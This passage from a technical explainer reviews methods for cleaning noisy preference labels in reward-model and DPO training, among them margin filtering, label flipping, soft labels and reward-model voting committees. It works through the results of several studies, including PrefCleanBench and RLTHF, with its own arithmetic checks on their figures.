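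The table applies both cuts to three pairs from HH-RLHF. The margins come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, who averaged them over ten reward models. (This is a group at Fudan University, not the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer.)

| Prompt | Mean margin | Signed margin above 0 | Signed margin above 1 | Absolute margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
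| How to study for a test efficiently | −5.86 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.003 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

In the running pair, both responses ask the user what kind of running or program they want, so they differ little in quality. In the last pair, the chosen response refuses to give the address, and the rejected one provides it.

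The absolute cut keeps the studying pair, whose label disagrees most strongly with the reward models' scores. If that label is wrong, the filter has kept the worst pair of the three. An absolute cut makes more sense when the builder also replaces the labels with the scorer's ranking. The two cuts are identical when the scorer created the labels, because the chosen response then always has the higher score.

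A small negative margin is weak evidence that a label is wrong. Suppose 80% of labels are right and a calibrated reward model, which has not seen the label, gives a pair a margin of −1. Before scoring, the odds that the label is right are 4 to 1. The margin divides them by e (about 2.7), which leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. The label is more likely wrong than right only when the margin is below −log(0.8/0.2), or about −1.4. This assumes that the labels and the scorer err independently, so the true break-even point is usually somewhat different.

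### Training on one slice at a time

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is the historical starting point for filtering on reward-model margins. They wanted to know what pairs with different margins contribute to training, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF training set, each time with the pairs in a different random order.
2. They used each model to score both responses in every pair, which gave ten signed margins per pair, and calculated the mean and standard deviation.
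3. They sorted the pairs by mean margin and divided them into ten equal slices.
4. They trained a new reward model from scratch on each slice and measured its accuracy on separate validation pairs.

About 25% of the training pairs had a mean margin below zero, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. This share is not surprising, because HH-RLHF is known to be noisy. Its crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

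A reward model trained on either of the two lowest slices did worse than chance on the validation pairs. The next two slices, with margins around zero, produced models with about 50% accuracy, so these slices alone provided almost no useful training signal. The remaining slices were all useful, but the top 10% did not produce the best model.

The results for the lowest slices are partly circular. The researchers selected these pairs because their labels contradict the pattern the ten models learned from the rest of the data. A new model trained only on such pairs will learn roughly the reverse pattern, and so fail on validation pairs that follow the usual one. This would happen even if the labels accurately recorded the preferences of people with a minority taste. The slice experiment therefore shows that the margin identifies labels that conflict with the majority, but it doesn't show that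 those labels are mistakes.

A comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence, since GPT-4 was not one of the ten models. The researchers sorted the validation pairs by margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 matched the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest. If GPT-4 is a fair reference, most labels in the lowest group are indeed reversed. The figures also suggest that the margins are overconfident. An agreement rate of 95.6% corresponds to a calibrated margin of about 3.1, far below the 9.16 for the home-address pair. (That pair comes from the training set, so the comparison is rough.)

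A filter that dropped pairs with a high standard deviation across the ten models would remove many of the clearest preferences, because the standard deviation rises as the mean margin moves away from zero in either direction. The studying pair has a standard deviation of 0.75 and the running pair only 0.22, but the studying pair's mean lies almost eight standard deviations below zero, while the running pair's mean is practically zero. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

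Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because all ten models learned from the same labels and differ only in training order, so they are likely to share many errors. A builder can avoid part of this problem by scoring each pair only with reward models that did not train on it, as Brodley and Friedl did with their classifiers.

### Flipping, soft labels and adaptive margins

Wang and colleagues tried to use the suspect pairs instead of discarding them. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the two lowest slices and retrained on each slice, and accuracy improved markedly.

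They also tried soft labels, which give the recorded winner a probability such as 0.9 instead of 1. With a hard label, a model can always lower its loss by widening the score gap. With a soft label of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, and rises beyond that. Soft labels helped most on the top 10% of pairs. With hard labels, the training loss on those pairs quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model was learning surface patterns. Pairs like the home-address one may teach a model to reward any refusal, whether or not refusing is right.

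An adaptive margin works in the other direction and asks the model for a wider gap where the preference is strong. It changes the loss to

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected − m)

where m is the pair's mean margin from the ten models. If the new model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the usual correction is 0.12, but with m = 2 it rises to 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. (The researchers print m outside the sigmoid, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. Their description only makes sense with m inside.)

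They recommend adaptive margins for almost all preference data. The loss for Llama 2's reward model also had a margin term, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed it because it helped less as the data grew.

In the main comparison, the researchers tested four methods: flipping, adaptive margins, both together, and adaptive margins for all pairs with soft labels for those with negative margins. They used three validation sets, one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training and adaptive margins alone scored highest, peaking at around 4,500 steps before declining. On the other two sets, those two methods fluctuated, while the methods that corrected or softened suspect labels were steadier and did better overall, so validating only on the original labels would have made cleaning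 the data look harmful.

The cleaned reward models also made reinforcement learning more stable. Without the usual penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, the model drifted away rapidly late in training under the ordinary reward model, but gradually under the cleaned ones. GPT-4-turbo judged the language models trained with the cleaned reward models clearly better on harmful prompts and only slightly better on ordinary requests for help. None of the four methods drops the suspect pairs, so this comparison doesn't show whether correcting them is better than deleting them.

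### An argument for large margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a theoretical reason to prefer pairs with large margins. Most datasets record only one label per pair. If 70% of annotators would pick Response 1, an ideal loss would weight the two possible labels 0.7 and 0.3, but a single label gives one of them all the weight. Collecting enough labels to estimate the true split is expensive. They calculate that an evenly divided pair needs 97 labels for an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence.

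They measure the damage by squaring the difference between the ideal loss and the actual one and averaging over pairs:

error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × mean of (score difference)²

Here p is the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. The part in brackets shrinks when p is high on average and varies little from pair to pair. The phrase "high and consistent" in the title refers to these two conditions.

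The formula supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because it treats the two factors as independent. A filter that keeps large score differences also increases the second factor. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, the mean squared margin rises from about 2.8 to 4.5 after filtering (calculated from the reported means and variances). For a single pair with a calibrated margin d, the difference between the two losses is (1 − p) × d, which is 0.09 at a margin of 0.2, 0.27 at 1, 0.24 at 2 and 0.14 at 3. By this measure, a near tie does the least harm of the four, because either label would produce nearly the same loss.

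The derivation also assumes that p is at least 0.5, meaning that the recorded label is always the one most annotators would give. The theory therefore does not cover mislabelled pairs, but the filter can still keep them because Lin and colleagues rank pairs by absolute margin. A pair stays in the data even when the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one.

Their case depends mostly on their experiments. They first checked the margin against GPT-4, which labelled 512 training pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest absolute margins, GPT-4 matched the original label less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest, it matched on 83%. The remaining 17% probably include some of the contradicted labels that filtering by absolute margin keeps. When the Fudan team grouped pairs by signed margin, GPT-4 matched 95.6%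 of the labels in the highest group, although the two studies grouped the pairs and prompted GPT-4 differently.

For the main test, they trained a reward model on all the data, sorted the pairs by absolute margin and kept the top 40% to 90%. They held the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs constant so the filter could not shift the data towards either type. Then they trained new reward models on the filtered sets and on random subsets of the same size.

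The new reward models had similar accuracy on 1,000 test pairs however the researchers had chosen the training data. Stricter filtering did raise "calibrated accuracy", the average of sigmoid(score difference) over the test pairs, but this measure can rise just because a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every score gap is 1 point. Its calibrated accuracy is 59% (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27). If all the gaps widen to 3 points, it rises to 68%, even though the model ranks the same pairs correctly. The increase is therefore not evidence that filtered data make a reward model better at ranking responses.

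The results after reinforcement learning are stronger. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each language model's responses to the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF test set. The last row uses DPO, with margins from a DPO model instead of a separate reward model.

| Language model | All data | Best random subset | Best margin-filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
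| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, which makes both the filtered and random subsets look better than they should against the full data. On Mistral-7B, a random 60% of the data beat the full set by 4.5 points, a fair indication of how much chance and picking the best result can add. It is fairer to compare the filter with the best random subset, which it beats by 6 to 11 points. Chance is unlikely to explain all four gaps. The filter may help the language model without improving test accuracy because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, though the experiments do not isolate that mechanism.

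Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, and those reward models fell below 50% accuracy. Very strict filtering had a cost as well. Performance dropped as they cut from 60% to 40% of the data, which they attribute to the model learning an oversimplified preference. That fits the Fudan group's experience with the top 10%. (PrefCleanBench includes a separate test of filtering by reward gap.)

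### Choosing which two responses to pair

These experiments start with existing pairs. Many dataset builders instead generate several responses to each prompt, score them all and choose two to pair. This makes large margins easy to get, and a rejected pair can be replaced with another from the same prompt, so the prompt is not lost.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest works badly when there are many responses to choose from. They generated 200 responses per prompt with each of four Llama and Mistral models, scored them with a reward model and trained each language model with DPO. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The length control is a statistical adjustment that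 reduces the advantage of long answers.

They identified seven positions in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For example, if a prompt's scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the positions two standard deviations from the mean are 6 and 14. They paired each position with every lower one, which gave 21 datasets per model.

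In most cases, the best pair was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean score and a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Small margins did much worse, with a win rate of 34.63% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above.

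Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss of the datasets they tracked but not the best model, and they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be garbled or off-topic, and a model can learn to avoid it without learning what separates a good response from a decent one. Extreme scores also tend to contain more reward-model error, because picking the lowest of 200 scores favours responses that the reward model happened to underrate.

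Their practical recipe uses the highest-scoring of all the responses as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as rejected. They describe the rejected response as an approximation of the point two standard deviations below the mean. But in a normal distribution, the lowest of five draws averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding the extreme tail probably matters more than hitting an exact position. The recipe also takes a lot of compute. With 400 responses per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with a published 48.2% for the ordinary method with five. The ordinary method fell to 42.0% when it used 400 responses.

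### Absolute quality and who wrote the responses

A margin measures the difference between two scores, not how good the responses are. Scores of 9 and 7 have the same margin as scores of 3 and 1, but only the first pair includes a good response. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of margin and response quality. It used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score responses from 0 to 9, and DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs at a time.

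Training on pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 gave an average score across six benchmarks that was 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a margin of 4 or more. Absolute quality had a larger effect. With the distribution of margins held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

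The margin contributed less when He and colleagues added their rules one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Requiring a moderate margin raised the average score from 42.15 to 42.60, though scores on two of the five benchmarks fell slightly. Then requiring high-scoring responses raised the average to 43.96. A builder with time to tune only one of these should probably focus on the quality of the chosen response.

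Which model wrote each response also matters. In the best version of the data, each pair had one response from the model being trained and one from another model, and either could be the chosen one. The model trained on this data averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks. When the researchers always rejected the model's own response, the average was 15.88, slightly below the model's average of 16.87 before preference training. A margin filter can cause a milder version of this problem without anyone noticing. If a stronger model wrote some of the responses, a stricter margin will often raise the share of pairs in which that model's response wins.

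### Raising the margin from one to five

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a wide range of minimum margins in Direct Nash Optimization. In this method, a language model generates several responses to each prompt, a stronger model adds one, and a judge rates them all. The language model then trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least the minimum margin, and the process repeats with the improved model.

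Their language model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o generated the extra response and rated every candidate from 0 to 6. The last column shows the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds. The starting model's win rate was 31.71%.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
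| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 38.99% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.38% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.13% |

Raising the minimum margin from one to five removed almost 99% of the pairs, yet all five win rates are within 2.4 points of each other. The chosen responses hardly changed, because they were already near the top of the scale. The stricter rules mainly selected pairs with worse rejected responses.

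This is compatible with the poor results for small margins in the other two studies, because Tsai and colleagues set a floor, while Xiao and colleagues and He and colleagues compared separate bands. A floor of one keeps all the pairs with larger margins, so pairs with a margin of one are only part of the training data. A builder who reads that small margins perform badly should check whether the researchers trained on small margins alone.

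The sweep has serious limits as a guide to choosing a threshold. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they do not know how much the results would vary between runs. They ran the sweep in a separate pipeline with at most 2,000 training steps per round, which may have limited the benefit of the larger datasets. A different pipeline with the same minimum margin of two reached 43.90%, so the pipeline made a bigger difference than anything in the table. They did not include a run without a margin filter, although the method's original developers had found filtering better than training on all pairs.

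GPT-4o's response was also chosen more often at the higher margins, in 35% to 38% of pairs compared with about 30% at the two lowest. Because GPT-4o was the judge on the benchmark, some of the measured gains may come from the language model learning to write like GPT-4o.

In their main experiments, the researchers adjusted the filter to try to offset one such bias, GPT-4o's tendency to rate its own responses highly. They normally required a margin of two points, but accepted a margin of one when the language model's response beat GPT-4o's. A builder with trusted labels could set this allowance from data by measuring how many more points the judge gives its own responses than others that people consider equally good.

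## How many pairs to remove, and whether to drop or flip them

Once votes or margins have flagged a pair as suspect, the builder can change two things: how much probability the label gives to the recorded winner, and how much weight the pair has in the training loss.

| Treatment | Probability for the recorded winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | Between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 | 1 |
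| Lower weight | 1 | Between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 |
| Drop | None | 0 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 |
| Relabel | 1 or 0, after a new judgment | 1 |

A soft label of 0.5 trains the model to give both responses the same score, whereas dropping the pair provides no training signal. The soft label suits a near tie but is wrong for a hard pair.

A builder can also leave every pair alone and correct the loss for an overall error rate e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the formula for this method, robust DPO:

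robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

In the oxygen example, where the model scored the better response 2 points higher, the ordinary loss was 0.13 for the correct label and 2.13 for the reversed one. With e = 0.2, the robust losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If 80% of such pairs have the correct label, the average is 0.13, the same as the loss on clean data. However, the robust loss also amplifies chance differences between pairs. At e = 0.4, for example, the formula multiplies the two losses by 3 and −2.

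The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but errors are usually more common on hard pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for each pair, which is more realistic but requires estimating all those probabilities.

### When flipping pays

Flipping a flagged pair corrects its label if the label was wrong, but introduces an error if it was right. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 pairs, and 60% of the flagged labels and 10% of the others are wrong.

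| Treatment of the flagged pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Flip | 840 | 160 | 84% |
| Drop | 720 | 80 | 90% |

Flipping repairs 120 labels and breaks 80, so it is better than keeping the pairs unchanged, as it is whenever more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Dropping the pairs gives higher precision than flipping them unless at least 90% of the flagged labels are wrong, because 90% of the unflagged labels are correct. Between 50% and 90%, flipping gives more data than dropping but at lower precision, so the better choice depends on how scarce the data are.

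The dataset's overall error rate also limits how many labels are worth flipping. If 15% of all labels are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels corrects at most 15% of the dataset and makes at least 25% of it wrong. Dropping those pairs instead would lose the same correctly labeled pairs, but it wouldn't add errors.

It is hard to find a group of labels that are mostly wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a training method that estimates the probability that each label is reversed. To test these estimates, the researchers reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset. A reversed label received a higher estimate than an untouched one 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the estimates for the reversed labels averaged 0.47, which means that, on average, the method still rated them slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

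If the estimates for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, only about 42% of the most suspicious fifth of labels are reversed ones. Flipping that fifth would do more harm than good, even though it contains exactly as many labels as the researchers reversed. The share reaches one half at about the most suspicious tenth. (The untouched labels, from UltraFeedback, probably include some errors of their own, so the true shares should be somewhat higher.)

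It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for flipping than for dropping. In the earlier audit example with three independent judges, labels that all three opposed were wrong 90% of the time. Labels that only two opposed were wrong half the time, so flipping them would gain nothing on average. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes building trusted sets of 256 and 512 pairs by flipping a label only if three language models all judged it wrong.

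### What is wrong with flagged pairs

This arithmetic assumes one of the two labels is right. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on HH-RLHF by comparing each label with the preferences of eight public reward models. All eight disagreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed on another 18.7%.

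In one pair with no support, the prompt is a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking with the dog to find out what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys, so flipping the pair clearly improves it.

The researchers then sampled 160 pairs across all levels of agreement and had three annotators judge each one. The annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliable labels. The table gives each source's share in three groups of problem pairs.

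| Source | All eight models oppose the label | Both responses are bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Flipping fixes only the first source. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, neither order teaches the model to refuse.

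The first column covers only pairs where most of the annotators, like all eight models, opposed the label, and the researchers had drawn just 40 pairs from that group. The 64% therefore describes why disputed labels were disputed, not the chance that a label is wrong when all eight models oppose it.

Yeh and colleagues used these findings to treat different groups differently. They flipped the labels that all eight models opposed and dropped pairs from the harmlessness half of the data on which only one to three models supported the label. They kept everything else, including contested pairs. By calculation from the reported shares, this flips about 7% of the dataset and drops about 8%. (The harmlessness "half" is really only about a quarter of the pairs.)

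They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the result. On 77% of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated its responses at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data. This was the highest rate among eleven cleaning methods, but with so few prompts the standard error is about 4 points. The model trained on cleaned data also predicted 83% of test labels correctly, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. But the researchers seem to have tested each model on its own version of the test set, and cleaned labels are easier to predict.

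### Thirteen methods on four datasets

The main evidence on dropping and flipping comes from PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, built to compare 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. Eight of the methods look for wrong labels:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and the method drops or flips a pair if the rejected response scores higher (two methods).
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself supply an average score margin, and the method drops or flips the pairs with the lowest signed margins (two methods).
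- Six public reward models vote, and the method drops or flips a pair if all six oppose its label, or if at least four do (four methods).

The other five use rules of thumb about data quality. Two use topic tags to select 6,000 prompts for complexity or diversity. Three drop or flip pairs based on how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

The four datasets are HelpSteer2 with the HelpSteer2-Preference labels (8,677 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996) and HH-RLHF (160,800). PKU-SafeRLHF is a collection of responses to harmful prompts. For each version of the data, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. A reward model outside the voting committee scored the trained model's responses, and the table shows the average reward.

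| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Lowest margins, drop | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest margins, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| All six oppose, drop | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
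| All six oppose, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Most of six oppose, drop | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Most of six oppose, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |

Dropping the pairs that most of the committee opposed gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. The gains were large on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but small on the other two. Flipping the same pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF cut the average reward to about half that of the model trained on uncleaned data.

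Five of the methods have both a dropping and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Dropping did better in 16 of them. Flipping did better than leaving the data uncleaned in only three, two of which used committee votes on HH-RLHF. The third was a gain of 0.005 on UltraFeedback.

To see why flipping did so badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote flagged and 50 that it kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to these prompts were generic or invented, so changing which one was preferred could not help. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

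The training procedure probably made these errors more harmful. The model first learns to imitate the chosen responses, so a bad flip gives it a worse response to copy, and DPO then trains it to prefer that response. Flipping labels only for a reward model would avoid the first problem.

The committee's advantage over GPT-4o must come from something other than split votes, perhaps simply from more accurate votes. Yeh and Li suggest that the committee is more likely to remove a pair of equally harmful responses because its votes split, but their rule keeps a pair after a 3–3 vote. If all six models guessed, the four or more votes against the label needed to remove a pair would occur only 34% of the time, while a single guessing judge would oppose the label 50% of the time. The committee would therefore remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge.

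The six models also took less time on HH-RLHF, needing less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, compared with about 16 hours for training and running the eight margin models. Using GPT-4o cost about $350.

### How many pairs to remove

When pairs are filtered by majority vote, the votes determine the removal rate. Yeh and Li don't report that rate, but on HH-RLHF it may be around a quarter, judging by the earlier eight-model committee. When pairs are filtered by margin, the builder has to choose the rate. Yeh and Li tried four rates, with the following average rewards.

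| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

They conclude that the best rate lies between 20% and 30%, close to the known share of noise in HH-RLHF. The table supports this only weakly. On UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the average reward, and larger cuts lowered it more. On HelpSteer2, removing 40% was best by a negligible amount. For one of the prompt-based methods, a rate of 10% gave the highest average reward on three of the four datasets.

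The results also vary too erratically to identify the best removal rate. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of the pairs lowers the average reward by 0.85, but removing 20%, including all of those same pairs, restores it. Differences of a few tenths may well be due to chance.

A better way to choose is to estimate how many labels are wrong and how reliably the scores identify them. If 10% of labels are wrong, a 30% cut removes at least two correct labels for each wrong one, even if it catches every error. That may be acceptable in a set as large as HH-RLHF. In HelpSteer2, which had already gone through two agreement filters, the same cut leaves only about 6,000 pairs.

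### How far to trust the benchmark

The win-tie rate, reported alongside the average rewards, is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o scores the cleaned model's response at least as high as the uncleaned model's. Because ties count as successes, the rate that indicates no effect is above 0.5. If two models are equally good and GPT-4o calls 30% of prompts a tie, for example, the win-tie rate is 0.65.

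This explains why all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 0.58 on UltraFeedback even though ten of them had a lower average reward than no cleaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping after a majority vote had a win-tie rate of 0.55 but halved the average reward. The win-tie rates were measured on only 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of 0.04 is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

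Yeh and Li report results for the margin methods, and for two of the prompt-based ones, at the best of the four removal rates. Even if the rate made no difference, picking the best of four runs would raise the expected result by about one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. The voting methods had no such advantage, which makes their win over the margin methods more convincing.

The result for pairs that all six models opposed is a more serious worry. Dropping them from PKU-SafeRLHF cut the average reward to 3.273, yet the majority filter, which drops all of those pairs and others, reached 8.478. It is hard to see why removing only the most suspect pairs would leave the model so much worse than removing those and more. Two other reward models ranked these models in the same order, so the scorer is probably not the cause. Training may have been unstable on this dataset, or something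 may have gone wrong in the run. Yeh and Li used the extra reward models in place of error bars and report no repeated runs, so the 8.478 and the 3.179 deserve some caution too.

The evaluation may also favour the voting filters, since reward models choose the data and another reward model grades the result. One of the two additional graders scored the majority filter slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback, at 0.560 against 0.563.

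Yeh and Li tested the majority filter with seven other training algorithms and four other base models as well. Including the main results, that makes 12 settings per dataset. The filter raised the average reward in all 12 on HH-RLHF, 11 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 10 on UltraFeedback and 8 on HelpSteer2. These are the seven failures:

| Dataset | Setting | No cleaning | Majority filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | CPO algorithm | 6.920 | 4.305 |
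| HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.176 | 6.015 |
| HelpSteer2 | phi-2 | 4.492 | 4.187 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama3.2-1B | 4.012 | 3.891 |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 2.996 | 2.943 |
| UltraFeedback | phi-2 | 2.712 | 2.644 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | KTO algorithm | 3.826 | 3.369 |

Most of these losses are small, but so were the original gains on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. The evidence for majority filtering is strong on HH-RLHF and weak on those two.

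One of the algorithms, robust DPO, corrects the loss instead of filtering the data. On all four datasets, it scored below ordinary DPO when the data was uncleaned (4.240 against 6.001 on HH-RLHF, for example) and improved when the majority filter was added. Correcting the loss did not replace filtering here, though a better estimate of the error rate might have helped.

None of these results measures label precision, because the datasets have no trusted labels to compare with. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they cannot tell how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it removed.

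### Flipping and relabelling in RLTHF

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for flipping. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF and in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They then flipped every pair with a negative margin, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the same model before DPO.

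| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the margin was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gain on HH-RLHF is clearly larger than that, but the gain on TL;DR could be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it broke. Their test shows that flipping suspect pairs can beat keeping them, but they didn't train on a version with those pairs removed, so dropping them might have worked even better.

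The paper's main method relabels selected pairs. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model trained on those labels finds pairs with low margins. The method automatically flips the pairs with the most negative margins, and people relabel some of the other low-margin pairs. The process then repeats with a new reward model. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, about 16 times the gain from labelling the same number of random pairs.

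Relabelling will probably work less well in practice than it did in this experiment. In place of human annotators, the experiment used the dataset's existing labels, after Xu and colleagues had flipped those that conflicted with a reward model's predictions. These corrected labels also served as the test answers, and another reward model can presumably predict them more easily than it could predict new human judgments.

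### Adding known errors

Researchers who lack trusted labels can corrupt some pairs themselves. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrupted 20% or 40% of the training pairs from UltraFeedback. They replaced the chosen response in each of these pairs with a rejected response to another prompt, and the rejected response with a chosen response to another prompt. Both responses were therefore off-topic, so flipping the pair could not have repaired it.

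They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO. At each update, they removed 5% or 10% of the pairs, choosing either random pairs or those with the lowest margins under the model being trained. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test pairs over five runs.

| Removal | No added errors | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random 10% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
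| Lowest-margin 5% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| Lowest-margin 10% | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |

Removing random pairs made almost no difference, but removing the same number of low-margin pairs added 2.6 points on the original data, 4.3 with 20% corruption and 5.6 with 40%. The benefit therefore came from which pairs the filter removed. At 40% corruption, accuracy stayed below chance after a 10% cut, which can remove at most a quarter of the bad pairs. Removing more low-margin pairs helped further at that noise level, but removing more random pairs brought no comparable gain.

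These gains did not carry over to other tests. On the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points at every noise level. That test may be unreliable here, though, because the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher on it with 40% corruption (56.4%) than with none (49.4%).

Random label flips are easier to correct than other errors, because reversing them restores the original pair exactly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a method that keeps suspect pairs but gives them less weight. With 10%, 20% and 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, its models had win rates of 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels, where 50% means equally good. Correcting the added errors can at best recover the original data, so some of this advantage must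 have another cause. The weights may also reduce the influence of errors already in UltraFeedback, or prevent overfitting.

### Why results on flipping conflict

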